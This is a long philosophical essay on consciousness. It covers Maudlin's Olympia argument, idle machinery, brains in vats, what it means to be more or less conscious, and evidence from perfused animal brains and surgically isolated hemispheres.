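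Now we build a second machine, Olympia, with an arm that moves from left to right, filling and emptying the same troughs that Klara did. The arm would do this whatever was in the troughs, so it is only replaying Klara's run. Someone who thinks that experience comes from computation would not expect the arm to have a toothache.

Maudlin then puts a float in each trough and attaches it by a chain to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds still at the matching point in the program. If a trough isn't as it was in the recorded run, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The arm stops and that copy of Klara takes over. Unlike the arm alone, Olympia would therefore respond correctly to any starting arrangement of the troughs, which means that the machine is running the program. But if the troughs start out as they did in the recorded run, no float moves, every copy of Klara stays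 still, and only the arm does anything.

Three claims now conflict.

1. Any system that runs the right program has the experience.
2. A system that does no more than a trivial computation has no experience.
3. What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm on its own does not. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so the third claim implies that either both have a toothache or neither does. The three claims can't all be true, and Maudlin gives up the first.

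Maudlin makes the third hard to abandon. If a thin piece of metal hung between the gears of each motionless copy of Klara, touching nothing, the copies would jam if released. On the computational view, Olympia would then no longer be running the program, and her toothache should vanish. If her chains slowly rusted instead, the toothache should stop on the day they became too weak to pull out the blocks, although nobody pulls them. Maudlin gives a similar case for the brain. Two recordings show exactly the same neurons firing in the same way, but between them someone has cut a connection that played no part in either episode. It would be strange if the person were conscious the first time and not the second.

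Maudlin's argument doesn't support the view that firing alone is enough for consciousness. He thinks Zuboff's scattered brain would not be conscious because each neuron would fire whatever the others did, and he concludes that active causal connections matter as well. He has no objection to a brain made of silicon or water pipes, since its parts would act on one another.

### Replies to Maudlin

Most replies deny that Olympia is running the program in the relevant sense. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), a system computes only if the input is an active cause of what it does, and the water in the troughs doesn't make Olympia's arm move as it does. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, sums up the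 puzzle: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." His solution is that computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing it, so idle extra machinery isn't needed.

Kanai and Ma give a similar answer. For them, a part of a machine counts towards realising the brain's structure only if it is active in producing the present state. In their example of two registers, the machine reads and rewrites the register for y at every step. The part that would respond if you interfered with it is also helping to produce what happens now. Olympia's copies of Klara produce nothing on the recorded run, so they can't give her the structure that the arm lacks. (Kanai and Ma call the arm the idle part, but in Maudlin's design it is the only thing doing any work. Their answer works just as well with the names corrected.)

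This condition deals with Olympia and seems reasonable for other cases too, but it needs a time limit. A neuron that fired half a second ago and is silent now was active during the last second but idle during the last hundredth of a second, and Kanai and Ma don't say which period is relevant. Their condition also conflicts with integrated information theory, which holds that neurons that stay silent can contribute to an experience.

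### A device that never has to act

Idle machinery can also limit what a network could do. In the follow-up paper *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a network of five neurons with two inputs. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switched on only one input and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green light, then attached to each neuron a clamp that measured its voltage and injected current only if the voltage departed from the recording.

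When the network received green light again, the clamps injected no current, and the neurons made one another fire just as they had before. But if the light had been red, the clamps would have forced the neurons to fire as they did for green, so the clamps' only effect was to rule out any other activity.

The network is only a stand-in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is conscious. Gidon and colleagues argue that functionalists must say the clamps alter the experience, because the system no longer follows the same rules. Integrated information theory has the same implication, since it calculates Φ from everything the system could do. They treat this as a problem for functionalism but not as a formal problem for integrated information theory, which is about what a system is rather than what it does. That may keep the theory consistent, but it doesn't make it easier to believe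 that equipment that never acts could remove someone's experience.

Kanai and Ma only partly avoid the problem. Their rule prevents idle parts from adding structure, but they also require a system to respond to interference as the brain would, and a brain with clamps ready to act would not. They could say that the clamps are outside the system and that we should test the brain's responses with the clamps switched off, but they would then need a reason for excluding the clamps.

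A simpler position is that consciousness requires neurons to actually cause one another's firing, whatever would have happened otherwise. When a parent runs beside a child on a bicycle, ready to catch the child but never touching them, the child still keeps the bicycle upright, even though the parent would have prevented a fall. Likewise, neurons still cause one another's firing when clamps are standing by, but not when a replay forces them to fire. On this view, neither the replay nor the scattered brain is conscious, and experience doesn't depend on rusty chains. The main difficulty is that many philosophers explain causes in terms of what would have happened without them. Anyone who holds this view needs another account of causation, and Gidon and colleagues rely on one when they say that the clamps leave cause and effect intact.

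It also doesn't rule out a simulated brain, because the simulation's stored numbers influence one another through the processor. But a stored record of all the simulation's states, played back in order, would count as a replay.

### A brain in a vat with recorded input

A vat could play recorded signals into a brain's sensory nerves instead of simulating a world. Unlike the replay, this recording controls only the signals that reach the brain. The neurons inside still excite and inhibit one another, and they would respond differently if the signals changed. Gidon and colleagues compare replaying only the inputs to wearing glasses that turn everything green, which doesn't interfere with the brain's own computation. Functionalists and integrated information theorists can therefore deny that the replay is conscious while accepting that this brain is. They can also accept that an isolated brain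 is conscious, as long as its neurons keep one another active.

The brain loses any influence over what it senses. It might send a command to look left while the recorded scene swings to the right. Even if the recording came from the same brain, random noise and new memories would soon make it try to do something it hadn't done the first time. Its experience could become very confusing. An enactivist who thinks that consciousness requires interaction with a world has a reason to doubt that the brain would be conscious at all, but that reason concerns the missing interaction, not what causes each neuron to fire.

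Zuboff's young man is harder to classify, even before the watchman arrives. His friends' machine can produce any pattern of firing, but Zuboff doesn't say how many neurons it drives directly. If it drives only the sensory nerves, the young man is an ordinary brain in a vat with prepared input. If it drives every neuron, his brain was already a replay while it was in one piece, and Cassander's objection applied even then.

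## What it could mean to be more or less conscious

If a brain in a vat receives recorded signals, its experiences might be very confusing. One person might call it less conscious than an embodied brain, while another might call it just as conscious but confused. They may agree about the brain and only be using "more conscious" in different senses, since the phrase can mean at least five things.

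- Being conscious at all: one brain has some experience and the other has none.
- Arousal: one brain is more awake.
- Range of contents: one brain experiences more kinds of thing, such as colours, sounds, bodily feelings and thoughts.
- Vividness: one brain's experiences are stronger or clearer.
- Total amount: there is more experience in one case, for example because two brains are having it instead of one.

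A brain can be more conscious in one sense and less conscious in another. Someone having a vivid dream is asleep, while someone lying in a dark, quiet room may be wide awake with little to see or hear.

When doctors describe a patient as more or less conscious, they usually mean something like arousal. Páleník (2024), in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, describes the clinical scale, which runs from deep coma to alert wakefulness. Some researchers add a second scale for content. Their questionnaire about epileptic seizures scores a patient's level of consciousness separately from the vividness of the experience, with questions about hallucinations, déjà vu and the feeling that another person is present. They think that level and content usually go together in healthy people but can diverge in illness. Páleník doubts that the content scale measures one thing, since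 it covers such different experiences.

The range of contents is also ambiguous, since it could mean what a brain is experiencing now or what it is able to experience. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* describes McKilliam's view that an overall state of consciousness is a set of currently available capacities, such as the capacity to experience colour. On this view, closing your eyes doesn't make you less conscious. An isolated brain can't receive signals from eyes, but it might still dream in colour, in which case it has kept the capacity.

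### Whether there is a single scale

In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that there is no single scale of consciousness. According to Páleník, they separate the contents that can enter consciousness from what a person can do with them, such as report or act on them. Sedation, for instance, might leave someone with only fragments of perception. If two states each rank higher on a different dimension, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen see no sense in which either is more conscious overall.

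Bayne and Olivia Carter later used the example of psychedelic drugs, which seem to make perception and imagination richer but impair attention and self-control. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* likewise rejects ranking birds, fish, octopuses and bees on a single scale. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* gives a medical reason to doubt a single scale, citing evidence that no single brain mechanism explains the differences between coma, sleep and wakefulness.

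However, a property can have several dimensions and still come in degrees. One person may have lower cholesterol than another but higher blood pressure, and we can still say that some people are healthier than others. We need a way to combine the dimensions. Suppose an embodied brain scores 9 for range of contents and 6 for vividness, and an isolated brain scores 2 for range and 9 for vividness. If we add the scores, the embodied brain has the higher total, 15 to 11. If we count vividness three times, the isolated brain does, 29 to 27.

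I made up these numbers, but even with real measurements we would need a theory of consciousness to know how much each dimension counts. If one brain scored lower on both dimensions, though, it would rank lower however we weighted them. The argument is therefore more convincing against a complete ranking than against every comparison. But Páleník, drawing on the philosopher Andrew Lee, adds that if consciousness has very many dimensions, and one brain must be ahead on all of them to count as more conscious, hardly any two brains could be compared.

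### Lee's defence of degrees

In *The Light & the Room*, Lee compares being conscious to having a light on inside. The light stands for whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, and the lit room stands for the particular way it feels. Most differences between your experience and mine are differences in the room. Lee thinks the question of whether one creature is more conscious than another is most naturally read as a question about whether the light can be brighter.

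Some experiences might be more vivid or complex than others without anyone being more conscious. Similarly, one tree can be taller or older than another without being more of a tree.

Another common objection is that a creature either is conscious or isn't, so consciousness can't come in degrees. Lee answers that everything either has mass or doesn't, yet some things have more mass than others. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue that the word "conscious" sometimes works the same way, so that having any amount of consciousness is enough to count as conscious.

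Lee has a good case that the question makes sense, but he doesn't claim to know the answer. He says a more conscious creature would need "more of whatever consciousness is", and nobody yet knows what consciousness is. If global neuronal workspace theory is right, he would treat the workspace as consciousness itself and its contents as part of what the creature is conscious of. An isolated brain might then have less in its workspace but be no less conscious. If consciousness is instead an activity of engaging with the world, isolation would end it.

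### Running the same brain twice

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are two experiences or only one when two brains are identical down to the last atom and go through the same conscious states. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. If a brain is in severe pain, it seems wrong to make a copy of it in the same state. If Unification is true, the copy would add no pain, so that reason against making it would disappear. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere, so under Unification nothing we did could add or prevent any pain.

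He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Measurements put the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers would get a reading of 3.1 by mistake. We can normally say that such readings are rare. But if identical experiences count only once, a mistaken reading that occurs a few times counts as much as a correct one that occurs very often, so we could learn little about the true temperature from our own reading.

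Zuboff takes the other side. He imagines two identical brains on an operating table, with surgeons swapping matching pieces until each brain is made entirely of the other's original parts. You never seem to move across the table, yet you end up on the far side, so he concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this puzzle is about personal identity, and that there can be two matching streams of experience throughout the operation, whichever one is yours.

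I think Bostrom has the stronger case, though one of his arguments overlooks a possible reply. He says that under Unification your brain might stop producing experience whenever it entered a state that had already occurred elsewhere. A defender of Unification could reply that both brains produce the same single experience. Even then, torturing someone would add no pain if an exact duplicate were already suffering, which is very hard to accept.

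Even if Duplication is true, running a brain twice doesn't make either brain more conscious. If the simulated brain in Chalmers's example adds a second stream of experience, the vat brain still has the same experience it would have had alone.

### Splitting a computer and using unreliable parts

Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. For simplicity, he assumes that running the right program is enough for consciousness, but says the examples could also use brains in vats. In four steps, he splits a computer that is running a mind.

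1. Current flows through the computer's wires as it runs the program.
2. We imagine a plane running along the length of each wire, dividing it in half. No current crosses this plane.
3. We put a thin sheet of insulation where the plane is, and do the same for the other components.
4. We move the two halves far apart.

Bostrom thinks the second experience must begin at step 3. Before then, current would have flowed across the plane if something had blocked half of the wire. Afterwards, each half would respond separately.

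This conflicts with Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on what is physically happening at the time. The insulation doesn't redirect any current, just as Olympia's idle machinery never moves. Someone who accepts Maudlin's claim has to say either that there were two experiences before the insulation went in, or that there is still only one afterwards.

The insulation might also be imperfect, or a computer might have unreliable parts. Suppose that each logic gate gives the right output 99 per cent of the time. The gates could still give 1,000 correct outputs in a row, with a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom would say that a machine with perfectly reliable gates had run the program, but that one with completely random gates hadn't, because a perfect run would be an accident. He finds it implausible that all the experience would suddenly disappear at some exact percentage of reliability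 between these extremes. There is also no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another.

He concludes that the quantity of the experience falls while its quality stays the same. A machine might produce 0.85 of an experience. A pain could drop from 1 unit to 0.3 and still feel exactly as bad. There would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person suffers instead of two.

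This matters for Chalmers's fading argument, which depends on Joe being badly wrong about how things look to him. If only the quantity of his experience fell, the basketball uniforms would look as bright as ever and Joe would be right about them. Bostrom has found a way for experience to fade that Chalmers didn't consider, but gives no reason to think silicon would cause it, and chips might be more reliable than neurons.

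A gradual change in the machine could instead mean that there is sometimes no definite answer to whether the experience occurs. Bostrom suggests that we could then use fractions to make our idea of a mind more precise. That might be useful, but choosing a more precise concept is different from discovering that there is 0.85 of an experience. His conclusion also has little bearing on actual vats, because if poor life support made a brain's neurons unreliable, they would almost certainly behave differently, and the content of the experience would change too.

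### Reading Φ as an amount

Integrated information theory offers a single amount, Φ, which *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) calls the quantity of feeling. Φ differs from the clinical level of consciousness, as Páleník points out, because an idle grid can have an enormous Φ. It also differs from vividness, since the grid would experience only empty space.

Φ may not be an amount of anything. If consciousness is a basic physical property like mass or charge, as IIT implies, every physical system should have a definite Φ. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett, 2019) argues that not every system does. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) finds that an earlier version of Φ mixed measures of how much consciousness there is with measures of what it is like, and suggests separating them.

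If IIT is wrong only in treating Φ as an amount of consciousness, it can still say which systems are conscious and describe their experiences by their structure. A large grid would still have an experience, but its Φ would not make it more conscious than a person. The four-unit system PQRS scored over 65 times as high as the computer simulating it, but that would not mean it was 65 times as conscious. IIT could still deny that the computer shares PQRS's experience. Barrett's objection is more serious, because if Φ has no definite value for a real brain, IIT may not be able to identify the conscious part of that brain either.

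### Comparing the three brains

The table takes an ordinary, awake embodied brain as the standard and assumes that both vat brains have good life support.

| | Embodied brain | Connected vat brain | Isolated vat brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious at all | Yes | Yes, on most views | Disputed |
| Arousal | Awake | The same, if its chemistry is normal | May stay awake or drift towards sleep |
| Range of contents | Senses, body, memory, thought | The same, if the signals are good enough | Nothing from the senses, though it may dream, imagine and think |
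| Vividness | Varies from moment to moment | The same, if its activity matches | Could be lower, equal or higher |
| Total amount, counted in streams | One | One | One if it is conscious, otherwise none |
| Brightness of Lee's light | Unknown | The same, if only the brain matters | Unknown |
| Φ | Probably high | The same in the same state | Depends on its state |

If a connected vat brain's activity matches an embodied brain's, and experience depends only on the brain, the two are equal in every row. We can therefore compare them without choosing a sense of "more conscious". The isolated brain is harder to compare with an embodied one.

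### Fewer contents and vivid experience

An isolated brain might still dream of a beach. Losing the senses doesn't have to remove colours and sounds from experience, because the brain can produce these itself.

The range of experience could also shrink a lot while its vividness stayed high. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* notes that people in dreams, in meditation or on drugs can have experiences that lack familiar features such as a sense of self, a location or the passage of time. An isolated brain might experience nothing but intense fear or a single bright colour. We can't easily judge how likely this is, because everyone who reports such states has a living body.

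Some views allow an isolated brain to be more conscious than an embodied one. On the brain-only view, it could have more vivid experiences if it had the right activity. IIT treats everything outside the conscious system as a fixed background, so an isolated brain could have a higher Φ than an embodied brain in a less integrated state. Neither view gives a reason to expect isolation itself to make a brain more conscious. Enactivists who require interaction with a world would rule this possibility out.

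The comparison also depends on which embodied brain we choose. If isolated brains can be conscious, one that is dreaming is more conscious, in nearly every sense except arousal, than an embodied brain in a coma with no experience. Someone sitting bored in a waiting room is more awake than the dreaming brain and has a wider range of contents, but the dreamer's experience may be more vivid, and each has one stream of experience. We can't say which of these two is more conscious without specifying whether we mean wakefulness, range of contents, vividness or number of streams.

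## What isolated brains and hemispheres show

An isolated brain can't tell anyone whether it is having a vivid dream or no experience. Researchers therefore begin with people who temporarily lost contact with the world and later described what it was like. They can then compare these people with brains and hemispheres that can never report anything.

### People who described it afterwards

While people sleep, chemical changes in the brain stop most sensory signals from reaching the cortex and prevent motor neurons from moving the body. Yet people still wake up and describe dreams. The anaesthetic ketamine can isolate the brain more thoroughly. Bayne and colleagues say that at some doses it blocks signals from inside the body as well as from the outside world, which allows surgeons to operate, but patients may still have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. This is evidence against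 the idea that experience needs constant signals from the heart and gut.

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the front of the pons, part of the brainstem, cuts almost all the fibres that carry commands to the muscles, so patients can only blink or move their eyes up and down. Their brains still receive sensory input, and they can see, hear and feel.

Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome can cut off most of the brain's input and output at once, because inflammation damages the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the body. Patients are clearly conscious at first, and many report intense hallucinations like those people have in sensory deprivation tanks. They then lose all movement, sometimes including the reflexes doctors use to test for brain death. Yet their brain scans look normal, and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, shows either ordinary wakefulness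 or slightly slower activity. Patients who recover are often confused and have forgotten much of what happened, but some remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

Some of these memories could come from the days before or after the paralysis was complete, but together with the EEG they make it very likely that at least some patients were conscious throughout. The main limitation is that the patients probably weren't fully isolated. Their loss of sensation is severe but not total, and part of the evidence for their awareness is that their brains respond to spoken commands, which requires hearing. Bayne and colleagues also mention a rare patient who was conscious while a combination of conditions temporarily took away sight, hearing, touch and movement.

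These cases make it hard to believe that losing sensory signals or the ability to act ends consciousness straight away. But all these people had living bodies, and most had lost contact for only a limited time.

### Brains kept alive outside the body

In the 1960s the neurosurgeon Robert White removed monkeys' brains and kept them alive by pumping blood through them, a technique called perfusion. *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues, 2023) reports that perfused monkey and dog brains have generally shown only rudimentary function, with much less electrical activity than normal. Other researchers perfused guinea-pig brains at low temperatures without drugs to block activity. Signals still travelled through chains of several neurons, and connections still grew stronger with use. So some of the brain's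 circuits can work outside the body, but this is far from showing that a whole brain can be awake there.

In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues connected pig brains, up to four hours after death, to a system called BrainEx, which supplied oxygen and nutrients in a fluid. They restored circulation in the small blood vessels and many functions of individual cells, and some synapses became active by themselves. The EEG remained flat, which Bayne and colleagues point out might be because the fluid contained substances that inhibit neural activity. They argue that if someone repeated the experiment at body temperature without an inhibitor, and organised activity appeared, we would have to ask whether the brain was conscious.

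Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) have since come close to this in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*. They perfused isolated pig brains with a fluid based on whole blood for six hours at body temperature, and in most of the experiments they also connected a pig's liver to the circuit. They looked for alpha and beta waves, which are EEG rhythms of roughly 8 to 30 cycles per second.

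| Time the brain had gone without blood | Liver connected? | Alpha or beta waves |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | No | Appeared within 30 minutes, but disappeared after 3 to 5 hours in four of five brains |
| About 14 minutes | Yes | Lasted until the end in all five brains |
| 30 minutes | Yes | Lasted until the end in four of five brains |
| 50 minutes | Yes | Lasted until the end in all five brains |
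| 60 minutes | Yes | Still present after 3 to 4 hours in all the brains, then disappeared |
| 240 minutes | Yes | None |

The bottom row suggests another reason why Vrselja's brains showed no EEG activity. Four hours without blood may have done too much damage for organised activity to return, even without an inhibitor. But the two teams used different equipment and fluids, so this is only a possibility.

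Guo and colleagues put it too strongly when they say that researchers consider alpha and beta waves a sign of conscious activity, because similar rhythms can appear in people under anaesthesia and in some patients in a coma. The waves do show that large groups of neurons were working together in a brain with no body. The question that Bayne and colleagues raised is therefore no longer hypothetical, but an EEG like this can't answer it.

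The liver's effect also supports Cosmelli and Thompson's claim that a working vat would need much more than a pump. Guo and colleagues suspect that the liver helped partly by producing ketone bodies, which the brain can use as fuel when it is low on sugar.

Shariff and colleagues separated the blood circulation of the head from that of the rest of the body in two anaesthetised pigs, leaving the nerves intact. A computer-controlled pump supplied the head with blood, copying each pig's own pulse and blood pressure. The brain's electrical activity stayed almost unchanged for five hours. This suggests that a machine can replace the heart for at least a few hours without disturbing the brain much. We can't tell from this experiment whether a brain on such a machine could be conscious, because the pigs were under anaesthesia.

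Bexorg, a company that Vrselja co-founded and runs, now perfuses whole donated human brains and uses them to test drugs. Irzyk (2026), in *This Week In Science*, reports that these brains have very little coordinated firing and that the company also keeps them under anaesthetic. The bioethicist Brendan Parent, who advises the company, says in an article quoted by Thought Shrapnel (2026) that the brains almost completely lack the coordinated firing needed for even minimal consciousness. The anaesthetic is a sensible precaution, but it means that these brains can't show whether an isolated human brain could be conscious.

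### Hemispheres that surgeons have disconnected

More is known about isolated hemispheres, because surgeons create them to treat severe epilepsy. In a hemispherotomy, the surgeon cuts the damaged hemisphere's connections to the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays signals to the cortex. The hemisphere stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply, but its seizures can no longer spread. It usually receives no sensory input, although a pathway for smell survives in some patients and a few other connections may remain.

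Patients are conscious afterwards, and many lead satisfying lives. They can't tell us whether the isolated hemisphere has experiences of its own, because the hemisphere that speaks receives nothing from it. The isolated hemisphere is probably large enough to support consciousness, since some patients have had a whole hemisphere removed and are plainly conscious with the other.

Hemispherotomy differs from the better-known split-brain operation, in which surgeons cut only the connections between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere of a split-brain patient still receives signals from the brainstem, the thalamus and the senses, and can still act on the body.

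### Slow waves in the isolated cortex

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG recordings of ten children before and after surgery. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere disconnected. The team made the later recordings between 7 months and almost 3 years after the operation. The children were awake and resting during every recording, and a neurologist removed any stretches that contained epileptic activity. The team included Bayne, Seth and Massimini, who had raised the possibility of islands of awareness.

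The team measured the strength of slow waves, at 0.5 to 2 cycles per second, and a quantity called the spectral exponent. An EEG mixes fast and slow activity, and the slow activity is usually stronger. The spectral exponent describes how quickly strength falls as frequency rises:

power ≈ c × fᵝ

Here f is the frequency, c is a constant and β is the exponent, which is normally negative. Activity at 10 cycles per second has a tenth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second if β is −1, and a hundredth if β is −2. So the more negative the exponent, the more slow activity dominates. In earlier studies the exponent was more negative in deep sleep, deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state than in wakefulness. It also indicated that people dreaming under ketamine and people with locked-in syndrome were conscious, even though they couldn't respond.

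After surgery, the isolated cortex had stronger slow waves and a more negative exponent in all ten children. On average, the connected hemisphere didn't change significantly. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children who fell asleep during a daytime nap. The connected hemisphere's exponent was close to that of healthy children who were awake. Although the patients were also awake, the isolated cortex's exponent fell between those of N2 and N3, the middle and deepest stages of sleep without rapid eye movements.

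The damaged cortex already had a slightly abnormal exponent before surgery, closer to light sleep than to full wakefulness. Disease may therefore explain part of the difference between the hemispheres, but it can't easily explain why the same tissue changed so much after surgery.

The isolated cortex wasn't in ordinary sleep either. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, and it had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Colombo and colleagues think the cortex may produce slow waves by default when it gets no input from the brain regions below it. Experiments on slabs of animal cortex cut off from the rest of the brain fit this idea. According to Bayne and colleagues, a slab of 10 by 6 millimetres became active only about once every 10 to 30 seconds, while a slab of 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves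 about once a second.

During a slow wave, many neurons fall silent together for a moment, which interrupts the complicated exchanges between different parts of the cortex. Integrated information theory treats these exchanges as essential, but one can think they matter without accepting the theory. In three studies, experimenters repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. People described a dream 12 to 45 per cent of the time and said they had experienced nothing 22 to 50 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they thought they had been dreaming but couldn't say about what. In a recent survey, people woken from the deepest stage reported no experience about 70 per cent of the time. People are also more likely to report no experience if slow waves were strong and there was little fast activity, which is the pattern in the isolated cortex.

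This makes it fairly unlikely that the isolated cortex has rich dreams, but it doesn't rule out all experience. Some people who say they experienced nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced.

### Brain networks that survive disconnection

Studies using functional MRI seem at first to support the opposite conclusion. The scans track changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of neurons. Regions whose signals rise and fall together form a network. The default-mode network, for example, includes areas near the front, back and sides of the brain that become more active when people remember, plan or daydream.

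For *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people who had had a hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people. They could study the default-mode network in only eight of the isolated hemispheres, because the others had too much damage in the relevant areas. In each hemisphere, they chose a point towards the back of the network and measured how its signal correlated with the signal everywhere else. Two areas are positively correlated if their signals tend to rise and fall together, and negatively correlated if one signal tends to rise when the other falls.

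In the isolated hemispheres, the back of the network still correlated positively with the front, and Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference from healthy people. But negative correlations with areas outside the network were significantly weaker than in healthy people. Two patients also had scans before surgery, when each had one network spanning both hemispheres. After surgery, each hemisphere had its own version of the network, although in one patient the link to the front of the isolated hemisphere was missing after five months.

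The study included only eight hemispheres, so it could have missed a fairly large difference in positive correlations. But its finding that some of the network survives is probably right, because Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) had found the same in two boys, in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*. The boys' isolated hemispheres kept several networks, including ones for vision, hearing and movement, even though blood flow was only about 37 and 76 per cent of that in healthy children.

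The surviving networks are harder to interpret. Bauer and colleagues consider default-mode activity necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. They cite evidence that the network's connections break down under anaesthesia and in disorders of consciousness. Colombo and colleagues stress that the network can survive anaesthesia, coma and deep sleep. Both claims can be true if the connections weaken without disappearing. Colombo and colleagues add that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences, which casts doubt on whether it is necessary for consciousness.

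The survival of networks in unconscious people is less puzzling given what the scans measure. Bauer and colleagues analysed changes with cycles of about 12 seconds to 2 minutes. Activity in two areas can rise and fall together this slowly even if slow waves silence their neurons every second or so. The surgery on the two boys also left the main bundles of fibres within the hemisphere intact. Blauwblomme and colleagues suggest that activity may simply follow this surviving anatomy, and that it might help to maintain synapses. A network on a scan may therefore show mainly that the wiring is still there, while the EEG shows more about what the neurons are doing.

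Some of the signal may not come from neurons. In the younger boy, activity in the isolated cortex seemed to correlate with activity in part of the cerebellum, although the surgeons had cut the connections between them. The correlation disappeared when Blauwblomme and colleagues removed the signal from a large vein. The hemispheres share a blood supply, so changes in blood flow can make disconnected areas look connected. This might also explain an older scan of a child whose disconnected left hemisphere seemed to respond during a task. But the networks within the isolated hemispheres remained after the researchers removed the vein's signal.

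Blauwblomme and colleagues also used a computer program to estimate how conscious each hemisphere of the older boy was. They trained it on scans of 26 patients in a minimally conscious state and 19 in a vegetative state. The program gave the healthy hemisphere a 0.96 probability of belonging with the minimally conscious patients, and the isolated hemisphere 0.65. Blauwblomme and colleagues describe the isolated hemisphere as closer to the vegetative group, but Colombo and colleagues cite the same result as placing it with the minimally conscious patients.

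Neither description deserves much weight. The boy was attending an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, but the program had no category for a fully conscious person. It was trained on data from brain-injured adults with two hemispheres, and the researchers tested it on one teenager.

### Why a hemisphere is a poor model of a brain in a vat

An isolated hemisphere falls into a state like deep sleep, but it has lost both its contact with the body and the world and the signals from the brainstem and thalamus that help keep the cortex awake. A whole brain in a vat would still have a brainstem and thalamus, so it would not necessarily fall into the same state.

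| | Signals from body and world | Arousal signals to the cortex | Living body supports it | Could anyone report on it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming person | Mostly blocked | Yes, but altered | Yes | Yes |
| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | Mostly lost | Yes | Yes | Yes, after recovery |
| Hemisphere after hemispherotomy | None, except perhaps smell | No | Yes | No |
| Perfused whole brain | None | Yes, if the brainstem is working | No | No |

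Colombo and colleagues' results suggest that missing arousal signals are the main cause of the slow waves. Surgery cut the connections between the hemispheres, so the healthy one also lost a lot of input. But it kept its brainstem and thalamus, and its EEG stayed close to normal wakefulness. The healthy hemisphere also kept its contact with the senses and the body, so the comparison can't show that arousal signals alone make the difference. The Guillain-Barré patients help separate the two, because they lost most of their contact with the body but kept their arousal systems, and their EEGs often resembled wakefulness.

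The slow waves are therefore weak evidence that a whole isolated brain would be unconscious, and they do little to settle whether consciousness needs a body. Enactivists who think consciousness requires interaction with a world expect an isolated hemisphere to be unconscious. People who think the brain is enough can expect the same, because this hemisphere is in a sleep-like state. If it had shown every sign of wakefulness, that would have been harder for enactivists to explain.

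A whole brain in a vat might still have trouble staying awake. The brainstem normally receives signals from the body, and nobody knows how well it would keep the cortex active for months without them. In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the cycle of sleep and waking breaks down as the illness continues. Isolation could be the cause, but these patients are also very ill and in intensive care. Bayne and colleagues accept that a brain might be conscious briefly without input but need it to remain conscious for longer.

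Whether an isolated hemisphere could be conscious also depends on the role of arousal signals. If they merely cause the cortex to become conscious, electrical or chemical stimulation might wake the hemisphere. If they are part of what consciousness consists in, the cortex could never be conscious alone, but a whole brain in a vat could be.

### Whether tests of consciousness still work on isolated brains

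Doctors can detect hidden consciousness in some unresponsive patients by asking them to imagine something and watching how their brain activity changes. About 15 per cent of patients in a vegetative state respond this way. An isolated brain can't hear the request, so researchers need a test that doesn't rely on the senses. Bayne and colleagues recommend measures of complexity, such as the perturbational complexity index from the experiments with magnetic pulses.

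In their reply, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen object that such a test needs a threshold above which we count a brain as conscious. Researchers set the threshold for this index using people who behaved as if they were conscious or who later said they had been. An island of awareness can do neither, so nobody can check whether the threshold applies to it. Cecconi and colleagues also object to treating consciousness as a single quantity, but a test could detect whether there is any experience without measuring how much there is.

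Bayne and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem with the threshold. Researchers have already checked the index on people who were disconnected at the time, because people who are dreaming or under ketamine can't respond but can describe their experiences later. The index gives the right result for them. Researchers can become more confident if several different measures agree, especially if a well-supported theory explains why the measures work. Bayne and colleagues compare this to the history of thermometers, which scientists had to develop before they understood what heat was.

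How far this answers the objection depends on what is being tested. A whole isolated brain has the same parts as a dreaming one, so a score well above the threshold would be strong evidence that it was conscious. Anyone who rejected that evidence would have to say that the missing body mattered even though the brain responded just as a conscious person's does. An enactivist might well say this, since everyone tested to set the threshold had a body. A high score would not refute enactivism by itself, but it would put pressure on enactivists to explain what the brain still lacked.

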